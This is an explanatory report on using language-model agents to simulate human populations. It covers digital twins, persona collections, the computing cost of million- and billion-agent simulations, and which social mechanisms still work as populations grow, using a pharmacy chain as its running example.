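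A new release may change a model's size, its training text and its training as an assistant all at once, so these results don't show that size has stopped helping. Lee and Wang (2026) partly separate these causes in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* by comparing three Llama releases that all have 70 billion parameters. They tested how well simulated people reproduced the links between real people's answers to different questionnaires. The newest release did worst on two of three measures, so changes in training can make imitation worse even when size stays the same.

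Progress in mathematics and code may do little to improve how well models simulate people. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Ziems and colleagues likewise found that programming and multi-step reasoning were among the abilities least related to simulation.

### Has simulation reached a plateau?

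In June 2026, Park told Sequoia Capital that "we have sort of plateaued with current modeling paradigm", because frontier models are meant to be rational and people often aren't. In August he told Latent Space that Simile was seeing an "early glimpse of scaling law". These statements are compatible because the first was about general models and the second was about Simile's own models, which are trained further on human data. Both statements help Simile sell its product.

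There is reasonable evidence for a plateau across recent releases. But the evidence from both Ziems and colleagues and SimBench goes against a plateau with size, since larger models usually did better. Most likely, larger models learn more about people from text, and training them as assistants then hides some of what they learned. A company with access to a large base model could test this by asking it for the distribution of answers before any assistant training.

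There is some public evidence for Park's August claim, but not much. Zhou and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same human interactions and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. It was 7.35 at 0.6 billion parameters, 5.28 at 4 billion and 4.95 at 8 billion. Before this behavioural training, the 4 and 8 billion parameter models scored 12.0 and 12.5, so going from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped only after the training, and only slightly.

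That experiment varied the size of the model and kept the data the same. Park's claim is also about data, where the public evidence is less encouraging, because the SOCRATES models soon stopped improving with more participants. If Kolluri and colleagues are right that those models were too small, data and size help only in combination. Simile could settle much of this by publishing its loss on a fixed set of people and questions, for several model sizes and several amounts of human data. The set would need to include risky choices and people who seldom appear in web text, because general models have gained least from scale on these.

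## Building a population out of simulated individuals

To simulate its customers, the pharmacy chain needs thousands of agents that differ from one another as real customers do. It can create them from population statistics or model each one on a real person.

### Personas from statistics and twins from people

Suppose the census shows that a town of 1,000 adults has 300 people over 65 and 200 people without a car. A program can write 1,000 personas that match both totals, but the totals don't show how many of the older people lack a car. It could be anywhere from 0 to 200, and older people without cars are the most likely to want home delivery. Modellers can avoid guessing by starting from complete survey records, each of which gives one anonymous respondent's age, car ownership and income, and repeating some records until the totals match the census. The program turns each record into a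 short description, and the language model fills in whatever the record leaves out, such as the person's opinion of couriers.

A digital twin starts from much more information about one person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, spending and other subjects, so that anyone can build twins of them. The great advantage of a twin is that researchers can check its answer to a new question by asking the real person the same question.

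Twins are expensive, and they represent only the people who signed up. In the 1,052-person interview study behind Simile's best-known accuracy figure, about 24 participants (2.3 per cent) had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent. A modeller who wanted a million agents could copy each of them thousands of times, but would still have only about 24 different people in that group.

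### Two hours with 1,052 people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, beginning with the person's life story and moving on to work, family and views on current issues. It also generated its own follow-up questions, about 82 per interview.

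The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

Each agent's prompt to GPT-4o contained the participant's whole transcript and notes that the model had written about it in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, the model described the kind of person who would choose each option, considered why the participant might choose it, and then picked one. The researchers compared these agents with two simpler versions, one with only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, and the other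 with a paragraph that the participant had written about themselves.

### What 85 per cent means

The interview agents gave the same survey answer as their person 68.85 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The published figure divides one by the other:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer (%) | Divided by 81.25 (%) |
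|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27 | 33 |
| Agent with four demographic facts | about 58 | 71 |
| Agent with the interview | 69 | 85 |
| The same person two weeks later | 81 | 100 |

If Ruth had taken part, her agent would have got about 69 of every 100 answers right. Ruth would have changed about 19 of her own answers, so at least 12 of the agent's 31 errors would be on questions where she kept her answer. The table also shows that random guessing scores 33, so the scale doesn't start at zero.

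The average accuracy mixes easy questions with hard ones, so a company that wants to simulate opinions should look at accuracy on opinion questions. The GPT-4o agents predicted people's marital status correctly 97 per cent of the time, but their views on whether the government spends too much or too little on space exploration only 33 per cent of the time.

Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. The interview agents matched 69.4 per cent of the remaining answers. Agents built from the participants' other survey answers did equally well, which contradicts the 2024 conclusion that interviews work better than surveys. Giving an agent both the interview and the survey answers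 raised accuracy by about three points.

The agents predicted people's choices in economic games poorly. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they were given about the person. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Giving an agent two hours of a person's life story therefore did not help it predict how that person would share money.

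The 2024 paper reported that, across five experiments, the effects among agents had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects among participants. One experiment largely determined that correlation, because its effect size was 9.45 and the others were all below 1. The researchers have since corrected this effect size to 0.41, and the correlation for the same agents has dropped to 0.68.

With Opus 5.5 the correlation is 0.91, but the agents with interviews overstate the typical effect by a factor of about five. This weakness in causal fidelity is not visible in the correlation. A researcher who used these agents to plan a trial would recruit far too few people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect one-fifth the expected size needs 25 times as many participants.

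### Asking twins something new

In the largest independent test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University invited the people behind Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. They put the same questions to the digital twins, whose prompts contained each person's answers to the original 500 questions. *Science Advances* published the paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in 2026, and Gupta (2026) reported its findings for *Science News* that September in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

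| Information in the prompt | Individual accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the language model's usual answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy includes partial credit for near misses, as in the SOCRATES tests. The 500 answers raised accuracy by 1.4 points over the model's usual answer. Their advantage over 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

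Correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order, and the extra information did improve it. Suppose two patients of the same age rate their interest in delivery at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. With demographics alone, both twins might answer 3. With full information, the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the keener patient now has the higher score. A correlation of 0.2 means the twins' ordering matches the real one only weakly.

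Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions. If nearly everybody trusts pharmacists and dislikes queues, identical agents that give those answers will do well on that measure. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, so identical agents would score zero on any question that everyone received in the same form.

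Group accuracy was also poor. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would estimate the average equally well. For a single survey question, calling ten people would cost much less than using a thousand twins.

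The twins also performed too well to match the people they simulated. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and chose the sensible option more often. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. The language model had probably picked up the well-known result from its training text.

The revised Stanford paper tested for some of these problems. Among 200 participants, agents given only demographic facts agreed with the person they simulated 61 per cent of the time and with a generic agent 75 per cent of the time. For agents given both interview and survey data, the figures were 73 per cent and 64 per cent. This is progress over the Columbia studies, where even the fully informed twins were closer to the generic agent than to the person.

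A newer model may explain part of the difference, but the Columbia researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. The questions probably matter more, because Stanford's agents predicted a person's survey answers after seeing that person's answers to other questions from the same survey, while the Columbia studies covered new subjects.

Two other tests support this explanation. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a benchmark that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions built from interviews with 54 people about health care, public surveillance and denser housing. The best models inferred people's present beliefs with 77.6 per cent accuracy but predicted their answers in new situations with only 68.6 per cent. The participants' own consistency was 85.7 per cent. When GPT-4o predicted that someone's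 attitude to health care would change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. But a pharmacy raising a fee most needs to know whether attitudes will change at all, and GPT-4o predicted that correctly only 49 per cent of the time.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a reason to publicise such failures. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training text contains many polls on presidential approval.

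For the pharmacy, interviews about health, errands and money would therefore be more useful than general life stories. Most companies have neither kind of interview, only loyalty-card records and old surveys collected for other purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) identifies a gap in published research on twins built from such mixed data.

### Agents that are too alike

Like the general models, twins give a narrow range of answers. In the Columbia studies, their answers varied less than those of the human participants for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Agents also exaggerate the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports both problems in tests by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, where synthetic respondents overstated the gaps between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal.

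These two errors can occur together because a population's variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their averages. Suppose half of the pharmacy's patients are over 65, and all patients rate delivery on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Average, over 65 | Average, under 65 | Standard deviation within each group | Overall average | Share of variance due to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
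| Real patients | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2% |
| Agents | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 80% |

The agents' overall average is exactly right, but their answers would lead the chain to target its delivery advertising by age, which hardly matters. The agents also vary less within each group, so their overall standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1.5.

Political opinions show the same distortion. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the Stanford participants but 0.57 among agents given demographic facts, so the agents' views followed ideology more closely than the participants' did. Among agents given interviews and surveys, the correlation fell to 0.38, still above the human figure, and the spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread. Newer models don't necessarily do better, since agents built on the older GPT-4o with the same demographic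 facts had 94 per cent of the human spread.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that agents' answers tended to be polarised, with two peaks where people's answers had one. Changing the agents' design had large effects, but adding detail did not steadily improve the match with people's answers.

### The same average with a different outcome

Loss of variety may do little harm in a survey if only the average matters, but it can change the result completely once agents influence each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with a threshold model, which can be applied to ten patients.

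Each patient switches to home delivery once a certain number of others have, and that number is the patient's threshold. A patient with a threshold of 0 switches without waiting for anyone.

| Population | Thresholds | Average threshold | Patients who end up switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Clustered near the average | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0 |

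In the varied population, the patient with threshold 0 switches, which persuades the patient with threshold 1, and so on until all ten use delivery. In the clustered population, nobody switches first, so everyone stays at the counter. If the chain gave three of these patients free delivery, the other seven would still stay at the counter, but if it gave free delivery to four, everyone would switch.

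A survey of patients' thresholds would find the same average in both populations. But a simulation with the clustered agents would give the chain reason to cancel a service that all its customers would have adopted.

The unusual patients matter most here. If the varied population had a second patient with threshold 2 instead of the one with threshold 1, only one person would ever switch. When nearly all the agents give the same answer, they are a serious problem for simulating rumours, fashions or bank runs, because they leave out the few people who start them. The modeller has to check that the agents are close to real people at the ends of the distribution, where there are fewest people to check against, as well as in their average and standard deviation.

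### A billion personas

One response to the lack of variety is to write many more personas. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent presented Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas. A language model read web pages and described the kind of person likely to write or read each one, then described people connected to them, such as a nurse's patient. The main purpose was to generate varied training data for AI models. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 8.3 billion personas. Running an agent for each of them is a separate problem, and doing so is expensive.

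To see what such a collection adds, write the share of agents who accept delivery as

$$\hat{p} = \sum_z q(z)\, p(\text{accept} \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is a type of persona, $q(z)$ is that type's share of the collection, and $p(\text{accept} \mid z)$ is the language model's probability that a person of that type accepts. Suppose 30 per cent of the town's patients are over 65, and the model's probability of accepting is 40 per cent for them and 70 per cent for younger patients. The predicted acceptance rate is then $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.7$, or 61 per cent. If 55 per cent of the older patients would really accept, and the figure for younger patients is right, the true rate is 65.5 per cent. Adding more personas in the right proportions would not correct this error.

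Census data can correct $q(z)$ when a model misrepresents who lives in a town. If the language model also invents the personas, both parts of the formula come from the model, and the personas add no information about the town. To correct the 40 per cent, the modeller needs evidence about how older patients behave, from twins, surveys or training on records of choices.

Inventing more detail for each persona can bias a simulated population's answers. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project page from Columbia, reports that more detailed persona descriptions shift simulated answers in a progressive direction. This is probably because the model's own biases affect every detail it adds.

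Large collections of personas are still useful for finding problems, where proportions don't matter. A chain testing its delivery app could include a persona who shares a phone with her son and one who can't read small print. If either gets stuck, the chain has found something to fix, however many such customers there are. But to estimate how many customers will get stuck, it needs data from real people.

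### Consent and privacy

A good twin, unlike an invented persona, requires private information about a real person. The Stanford team replaced participants' names in the interviews, but told them that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the data than current ones could. Participants agreed only to academic use of their data. They can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the university will try to honour requests to delete their data.

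Stanford holds the data. Three of the researchers, including Park and Liang, later co-founded Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. But they say that nobody has used or will use the interviews, or the agents built from them, commercially. Simile therefore has to recruit its own participants, and what it can do with their twins depends on what they consent to.

Participants can withdraw their data only while one institution controls it. Researchers have downloaded the public Twin-2K-500 dataset about 15,000 times. It contains no names, but if a participant asked to withdraw their answers, nobody could recall every copy.

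Stanford HAI lists reputational harm among the risks and calls for monitoring as well as consent. Ruth's agent could embarrass her by correctly revealing a political view she never told the pharmacy, or by giving one of its 31 mistaken answers in 100 to someone who treats it as hers. Consent to an interview doesn't settle who may question the agent or about what, and relatives who appear in a life story haven't consented at all.

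The accuracy results give some reason to collect less data. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, the agents' accuracy on survey questions fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with a summary of its facts gave 68.7 per cent, so the company could delete the transcript too. A pharmacy that wants to know about delivery could interview people for 25 minutes instead of two hours and skip the questions about childhood.

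## The computing cost of running many agents

Once a modeller has a population, every decision its agents make costs computing time. The companies that run language models for others usually charge by the token. The total for a simulation is

$$T = N \times S \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $S$ is the number of steps at which each agent makes a decision, and $k$ is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for one decision.

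### A year of ten million traders

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, recorded the token use of StockAgent, a market simulator in which a language model decides for every trader. They ran 500 traders and five stocks over six trading days. For each stock that a trader considered on a given day, the program sent the model a prompt with the trader's style and account, the news and some forum posts, and the model replied with an order or with none. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open one with 8 billion parameters. The traders made 10,710 decisions, or 21.42 each, at about 3,441 tokens per decision:

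$$500 \times 21.42 \times 3{,}441 \approx 36.9 \text{ million}$$

Each trader used about 12,300 tokens per day. The total rose almost in proportion to the number of traders. It was 3.6 million tokens for 50 traders and 7.4 million for 100.

Ten million such traders over a year of 250 trading days would need

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 250 \times 12{,}300 \approx 31 \text{ trillion}$$

tokens. Each dollar in the price of a million tokens therefore adds $31 million to the bill. Prices range from cents for small open models to several dollars for leading commercial ones, so the estimates below use $1 per million as a round figure. The single run that Park imagined, at $100 million, would pay for this one as long as a million tokens cost less than about $3.25.

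Traders use relatively few tokens because they only have to choose an order. Residents of the 25-person town simulated in *Generative Agents* use far more. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) reports that simulating the town for two days took 25.4 million tokens, or about 508,000 per resident per day, which is 41 times the traders' figure. At that rate, ten million residents would need about 1,270 trillion tokens for 250 days, at a cost of $1.27 billion. Simile's long-term vision of "trillions of interacting decisions" would cost about $3.4 billion per trillion decisions, even at the traders' 3,441 tokens per decision.

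The simplest way to reduce computation is to make each decision shorter. *Affordable Generative Agents* cut the town's token use to 10.9 million, 43 per cent of the original. In a town of three residents, it cut token use to 31 per cent. The reduction was smaller in the larger town because the new design didn't change the residents' reactions and reflections, which use more tokens when there are more people to react to.

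*MobileCity* (2025), a simulator of city life, shortens the model's replies. The program lists the actions a resident can take, and the model returns only the number of its choice. When two residents meet, the model picks which memories each passes to the other and adjusts how much they like each other, instead of writing a conversation. Residents cannot take actions the modeller did not list, and the simulation loses anything that might have come up in conversation.

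Using a smaller model lowers the price of each token, but it tends to reduce every agent's fidelity, because larger models have usually imitated people better.

### Waking only some of the agents

People spend most of the day not posting on social media, so a simulation can skip each agent in most steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, simulated X and Reddit with up to a million agents, in steps of three minutes. The program gives each agent a probability of being active in each hour of the day, draws the active agents at random, and prompts only those agents. If the average share of agents active is $a$, the total falls to $aNSk$.

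In the largest run, 196 agents modelled on real users with many followers shared a network with a million invented ones. A prominent user had a 10 per cent chance of waking at each step and an ordinary user had 1 per cent. The run lasted 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and finished within a week on 24 A100s, a type of Nvidia processor for AI. We can work out how much the million agents did:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 60 = 600{,}000$$

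An ordinary agent woke 0.6 times on average. The chance that it never woke was $0.99^{60}$, or 55 per cent, so more than half of the population took no part. Waking everyone at every step would have taken 100 times as many decisions and up to two years on the same processors.

Waking fewer agents can also make a simulation more realistic. Yang and colleagues recreated the spread of real rumours on X, using each user's past posts to set the hourly probability that their agent would wake. When they reran 28 of these cases with every agent awake at every step, the agents acted so often that the spread no longer resembled the real one. The million-agent run had no such records, and its ordinary users all had the same 1 per cent chance of waking. None of them were therefore heavy users, and the three-hour run was too short for most users to answer each other.

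The rumour tests were also much smaller, with 100 to 700 users each. The simulated curves missed the real ones by about 30 per cent on average, and the chains of reposts were too short. For the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues invented the false news stories, so there is no real case to compare the result with.

Besides processing tokens, a Reddit simulation has to rank posts for each agent with a recommendation system and record every like and comment in a database. In one experiment on four processors, a step took 0.83 minutes with 1,000 agents and 15 minutes with 10,000, which is 18 times as long for ten times the agents. Yang and colleagues suggest speeding up the database as well as the language model.

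### Spreading the work over many machines

AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University, ran more than 10,000 agents through 5 million interactions with each other and their surroundings, about 500 per agent. Cao and colleagues note that it relies on parallel execution, in which many processors work on different agents at once.

Distributing the work across machines shortens the running time but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The running time can shrink only so far, because some decisions depend on others. If a neighbour's story about a late parcel might change an agent's mind about home delivery, the program can't send that agent's prompt until the neighbour's reply is back. Suppose each day contains ten such exchanges in a row and the model needs five seconds for each. A year of 250 days then takes about three and a half hours at best, however many machines share the work.

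A simulator that queries the language model for every agent also remains slow. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) compared several simulators on how posts spread through two social media datasets. On one, AgentSociety spent an average of 353 seconds per post waiting for the language model. The paper's method, TriSim, uses the language model only for a selected group of users and took about 20 seconds. On the other dataset, AgentSociety took 2,613 seconds and TriSim took 560.

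### One answer for each type of person

Chopra and colleagues save far more by putting questions to the model about types of people, which they call archetypes. Suppose Ruth's prompt contains only her sex, age group, income band and borough. Everyone who shares those has the same prompt, so there is no point in sending it thousands of times. The program sends it $M$ times and takes the share of "yes" answers as the probability that a person of that type says yes:

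$$p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \xi_j$$

Here $\xi_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ for type $k$ is yes and 0 if no. Each agent of that type then makes its own random draw with probability $p_k$, so two agents of the same type can still choose differently. The computation required now depends on the number of types instead of the number of agents. Cao and colleagues use a similar idea for traders, where all traders of the same type share one reading of the news.

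Chopra and colleagues tested this on New York City during the Covid pandemic, using their AgentTorch software. The 8.4 million agents have ages, incomes and households that match census data, and they meet at home, at work and on the move. Each week the language model, GPT-3.5, determines whether the members of each type isolate at home and whether they work. Its prompt contains the person's characteristics, the number of new cases nearby, how long the pandemic has lasted and any stimulus payment. The case numbers come from the simulation, so the agents respond to the effects of their earlier decisions. When fewer people work, there are fewer contacts, which changes the next week's cases.

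One weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 people. The researchers sent each prompt three times, so the estimated probability for a type could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. Sending each prompt more times improved GPT-3.5's results. When they sent it only a few times, switching to the stronger GPT-4o also improved the results.

#### Did more detail help?

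Chopra and colleagues tested how much the agents needed to know by comparing three prompts for the period from December 2020 to March 2021. The first contained only personal characteristics, the second added the state of the epidemic, and the third also added stimulus payments. With each addition, the simulated changes in labour-force participation correlated more closely with official figures for each borough.

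Even with the fullest prompt, the correlation was positive in only three of the five boroughs, with about 5 million people between them. Four months is a short period for a correlation, particularly if the official figures are monthly. GPT-3.5's training data may also have covered the pandemic. That would be look-ahead leakage, in which a model appears to forecast events that were in its training data, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally rule it out.

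In a separate test, the researchers calibrated three versions, each with a different kind of agent, on the city's past infections and unemployment, then compared their forecasts. Both versions with a language model were limited to 300 queries per step. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better).

| Who decides | Agents | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
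| One query per agent | 300, scaled up to the city | 57.0 | 4,312 |
| One set of queries per type | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |

Squaring the errors exaggerates the differences. After taking square roots, the typical infection error was much lower with types than with rules (about 10 versus 54), and the typical unemployment error was modestly lower (5.0 versus 6.4).

The comparison with individual agents shows only how best to use 300 queries, because a model of 300 people is a poor substitute for a city in which infections pass along millions of contacts. It can't show whether 8.4 million individual decisions would have been better than decisions made for each type of person, since that many would be too expensive to run.

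#### From 50 hours to 5 minutes

Chopra reports that simulating the 8.4 million New Yorkers took 50 hours with a conventional agent-based model and 5 minutes with AgentTorch. A conventional program goes through the residents one at a time. AgentTorch gets most of its speedup by keeping each characteristic, such as infection status, in one long list for the whole city and updating the list in a single operation on a graphics processor. The 50 hours therefore reflect an older way of running rules and don't indicate how much computing time 8.4 million language-model agents would need. For language-model agents, Chopra and colleagues found that querying the model by type of agent took 95 per cent less running time than querying it for each agent.

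A run this short is easy to repeat under different conditions. Chopra and colleagues added 30 weeks to the length of the pandemic in the prompts to simulate a later Delta wave. The agents were less willing to isolate, and the outbreak was larger. A rule-based model could show this effect only if its author had already written a rule for fatigue. However, there was no real late Delta wave to compare the result with, so the size of the effect depends entirely on how GPT-3.5's output changed when the prompt contained a larger number.

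Grouping people into types discards their individual histories. Ruth's decision depends on what happened to her neighbour's parcel, and once prompts include such facts, people can no longer share them. Fifteen yes-or-no facts about each person would turn 400 possible queries into $400 \times 2^{15}$, or about 13 million, which is more than the population of New York City. The method therefore suits decisions that depend mainly on age, income and news that everyone hears, but is a bad choice for anything that spreads by persuasion.

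### A small model that copies a large one

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated the most agents, in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. Their system, Light Society, simulated how opinions spread among a billion agents. It relies on distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large model's answers.

In the simulation, each agent agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about a statement, such as that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment. The best-connected 200 million agents are influencers. In each of 100 rounds, 1 per cent of the influencers try to persuade everyone they are linked to among the other 800 million.

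The billion agents share only 10,000 different profiles, drawn from the World Values Survey, so each profile has about 100,000 copies. The outcome of an attempt depends on four things, which are the influencer's profile and opinion and the target's profile and opinion. That leaves

$$10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3 \times 3 = 900 \text{ million}$$

possible situations. For each topic, Guan and colleagues had a large model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide about 400,000 of them, or one in 2,250. They trained a small neural network on those answers, used it to fill in all 900 million, and stored the results in a table. During the simulation no model runs at all. The program looks up each outcome.

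The copy makes errors that ordinary accuracy scores may not reflect. Guan and colleagues compared versions of the network from different points in its training on the statement that people will build a city on Mars within 50 years. The version with the best score for individual answers got the share of people who changed their minds wrong by 7.1 percentage points, while a version with a slightly lower score was off by only 2.5 points. That share matters more in a simulation with 100 rounds, because each round starts from the opinions left by the last one. The researchers therefore used both measures to choose the network for the billion-agent run.

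The table also removes chance from each encounter. If the large model would persuade a certain kind of person 60 per cent of the time, then with a table that holds one answer per situation, that kind of person is persuaded every time. Five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01 per cent, but this agreement reflects how little randomness is left and is not evidence that the result is right.

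Guan and colleagues checked the copy against the original in a smaller network of 10,000 agents, replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the large model's decisions with the copy's. The opinion curves kept the same general shape throughout, which is good evidence that the copy is adequate for the overall course of opinion on that topic. But the test compared the copy only with Gemini, so any mistake Gemini makes about people passes into the table. A new topic also needs a new set of answers, and the agents can't remember an earlier conversation or give a reason that hasn't been recorded.

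### How many decisions the language model made

The headline populations look different when we count the decisions that a language model actually made.

| Simulation | Agents | Decisions by a language model | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockAgent, six days | 500 | 10,710 | 21 |
| AgentSociety | Over 10,000 | About 5 million, if each interaction took one | About 500 |
| OASIS, largest run | 1 million | About 600,000 | 0.6 |
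| AgentTorch, New York | 8.4 million | About 400 for each weekly choice | One per 21,000 agents |
| Light Society | 1 billion | About 400,000 per topic, all before the run | One per 2,500 agents |

The billion-agent simulation used fewer language-model decisions than the million-agent one, and AgentSociety's 10,000 agents probably used more than all the others together. The large simulations are still useful because infections and opinions pass between millions of separate agents in them, which a small run can't reproduce. But the number of different situations a model was asked about limits how much human variety a run can contain, so a customer needs to know that number as well as the number of agents.

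For many commercial questions, the cost hardly matters. If the pharmacy chain asks 100,000 separate agents one question about delivery, at 3,441 tokens each, it pays about $340 and has no reason to group them into types. Having every agent make a decision daily for a year would cost about $126,000. But patients only need to think about delivery when a prescription runs out, and running each agent once a month would cost about $4,100 a year while still giving every patient a separate history.

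## Which social processes survive in a larger population

Modellers usually test a 100,000-agent simulation on a hundred agents first, because a small run costs little. The small run is a reliable guide only if the processes that connect the agents work the same way at both sizes, and many don't. When agents pair up at random each round, two particular agents in a group of 10 meet about once every 9 rounds. In a population of 1,000 they meet about once every 999 rounds, so they have little reason to return a favour. A story told to four people reaches most of a group of five but hardly anyone in a town of 5,000, while a notice on a public board can reach everyone in both.

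Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, introduced an audit, a procedure for predicting before a large run which social mechanisms will still work in it. The audit splits a mechanism such as gossip or punishment into the routes by which information reaches decisions:

$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}$$

Here $E(N)$ is the mechanism's effect in a population of $N$ agents, compared with the same population without the mechanism. Route $j$ reaches a share $q_j$ of decisions, and $\Delta_j$ is how much it changes a decision it reaches. The last term covers routes that strengthen or weaken each other. Modellers can often work out $q_j$ from the program before running it, but for a language model they have to measure $\Delta_j$ by prompting the model many times.

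One of the gossip tests shows how the formula works. Rule-based agents decide whether to give something to a partner, and on average they give 65 per cent of the time. An agent who has heard that the partner once refused someone gives a fifth as often, or 13 per cent of the time, so $\Delta$ is −0.52. After each refusal, the victim tells four randomly chosen agents. In another version, a public record shows the refusal to everyone.

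| Route | Share of decisions reached | Share × −0.52 | Measured effect on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Private gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | About 0.93 | −0.48 | About −0.48 |

The effect is negative because these agents punish by withholding gifts, and nobody behaves better in response. The agents reacted to bad news the same way throughout, but they almost never received any in the larger population.

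### Changing one part of the model

Wu and Xiao ran further rule-based tests to find which features make a process depend on population size. When agents remembered how recent partners had treated them and responded in kind, cooperation collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40 agents. Giving each agent a fixed partner restored cooperation.

In a test of consensus, each agent repeatedly adopted the majority opinion among itself and four others. When the four could come from anywhere in the population, everyone agreed at every size up to 100,000. When they were the nearest neighbours on a ring, populations of about 30 or more agents got stuck in separate blocks of opinion. Adding a few long-distance links restored consensus.

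Larger groups can also be better at finding the truth, provided their members judge separately. When each agent had a private clue that was right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 11 agents was right 75 per cent of the time, and a vote among a large group was always right. When agents instead decided in turn and copied earlier choices once one side led by two, accuracy stayed at about 69 per cent at all group sizes, because only about four agents ever used their own clues. A retail chain that simulates customers who read each other's reviews would therefore learn little more from 100,000 of them than from 100.

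A single line of code can determine whether a social process appears to survive in a larger population. In one model, bad reports lowered an agent's reputation by an amount divided by the population size, as happens when a program averages reports over everybody. The effect of reputation shrank from −0.43 to zero as the population grew, but stayed near −0.45 without the division. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that reputation doesn't work in large societies.

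### How far gossip carries

The audit can also predict roughly when gossip will fail. Suppose that in each round a share $k$ of agents misbehave, each victim tells $f$ people, and a report remains in memory for $\tau$ rounds. About $kf\tau$ people then hold a current report about any given agent, and the chance that the agent's next partner is one of them is

$$q \approx \frac{k f \tau}{N-1}$$

If 30 per cent misbehave, each victim tells 4 people and reports last 10 rounds, about 12 people know. That is 20 per cent of the possible partners in a population of 61, but only 1.2 per cent in a population of 1,001. Telling 8 people about something they forget after 5 rounds also gives 12. If we say that gossip fails once it reaches fewer than 20 per cent of decisions, both versions fail at the same size, 61. In general, the failing population size is proportional to the number of people told multiplied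 by the lifetime of the message:

$$N_c \propto f\tau$$

In the simulations, two systems with the same product failed at a population of 63.1. Across all settings, the fitted exponent was 1.00 (interval 0.97 to 1.04), so doubling the product doubles the population at which a system fails.

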